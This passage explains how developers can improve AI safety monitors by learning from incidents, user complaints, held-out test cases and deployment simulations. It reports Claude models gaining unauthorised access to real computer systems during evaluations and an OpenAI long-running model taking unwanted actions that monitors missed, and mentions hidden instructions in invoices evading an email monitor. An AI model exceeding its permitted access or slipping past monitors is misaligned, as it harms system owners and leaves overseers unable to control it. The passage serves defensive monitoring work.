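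Complaints and corrections from users can also reveal misses, whatever score the monitor gave. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find a model's failures from how users respond. For example, an employee might point out that the email assistant sent the wrong file. But an attacker who got what he wanted has no reason to complain, so this method is better at finding a model's mistakes than deliberate misuse.

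Reviews should also include records that no monitor covered. On 23 July 2026, Anthropic began to review transcripts of its cybersecurity evaluations, which had run without its usual classifiers and monitoring. That day it found transcripts in which Claude might have accessed the internet, and it stopped the evaluations. It later reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes them to a misconfigured evaluation environment. The earliest incidents dated from April, about three months before the review.

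### Turning incidents into training and test cases

An incident can reveal a kind of threat missing from the specification. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model designed to work on its own for long periods took unwanted actions during limited internal use that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new evaluations. It also built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions, because steps that looked acceptable on their own could add up to something nobody would have approved. Data on such agents therefore needs labels for whole runs as well as for single steps.

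To test the new monitor, OpenAI recreated a small set of internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model on them again. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. This evidence is encouraging but limited. OpenAI gives no counts and notes that the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier misbehaviour. Because the test reused known incidents, it also doesn't measure how well the monitor detects new kinds of misbehaviour.

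A developer can turn an incident into data as follows:

1. Save the full record, including the version of the model and the monitor's score.
2. Work out why the monitor missed it, and add the kind of threat to the specification.
3. Search stored traffic for similar cases.
4. Create variants in other languages, formats and lengths, along with harmless cases that closely resemble them.
5. Assign the incident and all its variants to either training or testing.
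6. Retrain the monitor, reset the threshold, and test it on both old and new threats.

If the email monitor misses an instruction hidden in a Japanese invoice, for example, the developer could add both German contracts with hidden instructions and ordinary Japanese invoices that ask for payment.

Developers must keep some incidents, with all their variants, for testing only, because a monitor that catches an incident it trained on may still miss similar attacks. Reserving the most recent incidents also lets developers test how the monitor handles newer threats.

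When there are only a few incidents, reserving some for testing leaves fewer for training and still gives an imprecise test. With ten incidents, a developer might train on six and test on four. Even if the monitor catches all four, its true miss rate on such incidents could be as high as 53%, assuming the four are a random sample of them. The developer can later move the four into the training set, but only after collecting newer incidents to replace them. It also makes sense to keep one older test set unchanged, so that the developer can compare successive versions of the monitor on the same cases.

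Incidents don't show how common each kind of threat is, so developers still need random reviews to estimate the shares.

Fixing the model can also make incident data less representative. After its 2026 incidents, Anthropic renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. If such changes work, later models will make fewer of the recorded mistakes, and other kinds may make up a larger share of those that remain. The developer then has to collect errors from the new version, as in the driving simulation.

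OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method can provide some data on a new model before its release. OpenAI takes recent conversations, replaces the old model's reply with one from the new model, then searches the new replies for failures and estimates how often each kind will occur. After release, it checks these estimates against the rates in real traffic. Starting from real conversations helps because, as Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, artificial test prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests.

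Developers could run a monitor on these new replies to check its threshold and find what it misses before releasing the new model. But the users in the recorded conversations were responding to the old model. If the new model answers differently, users may ask different follow-up questions, which will appear only in traffic collected after release.
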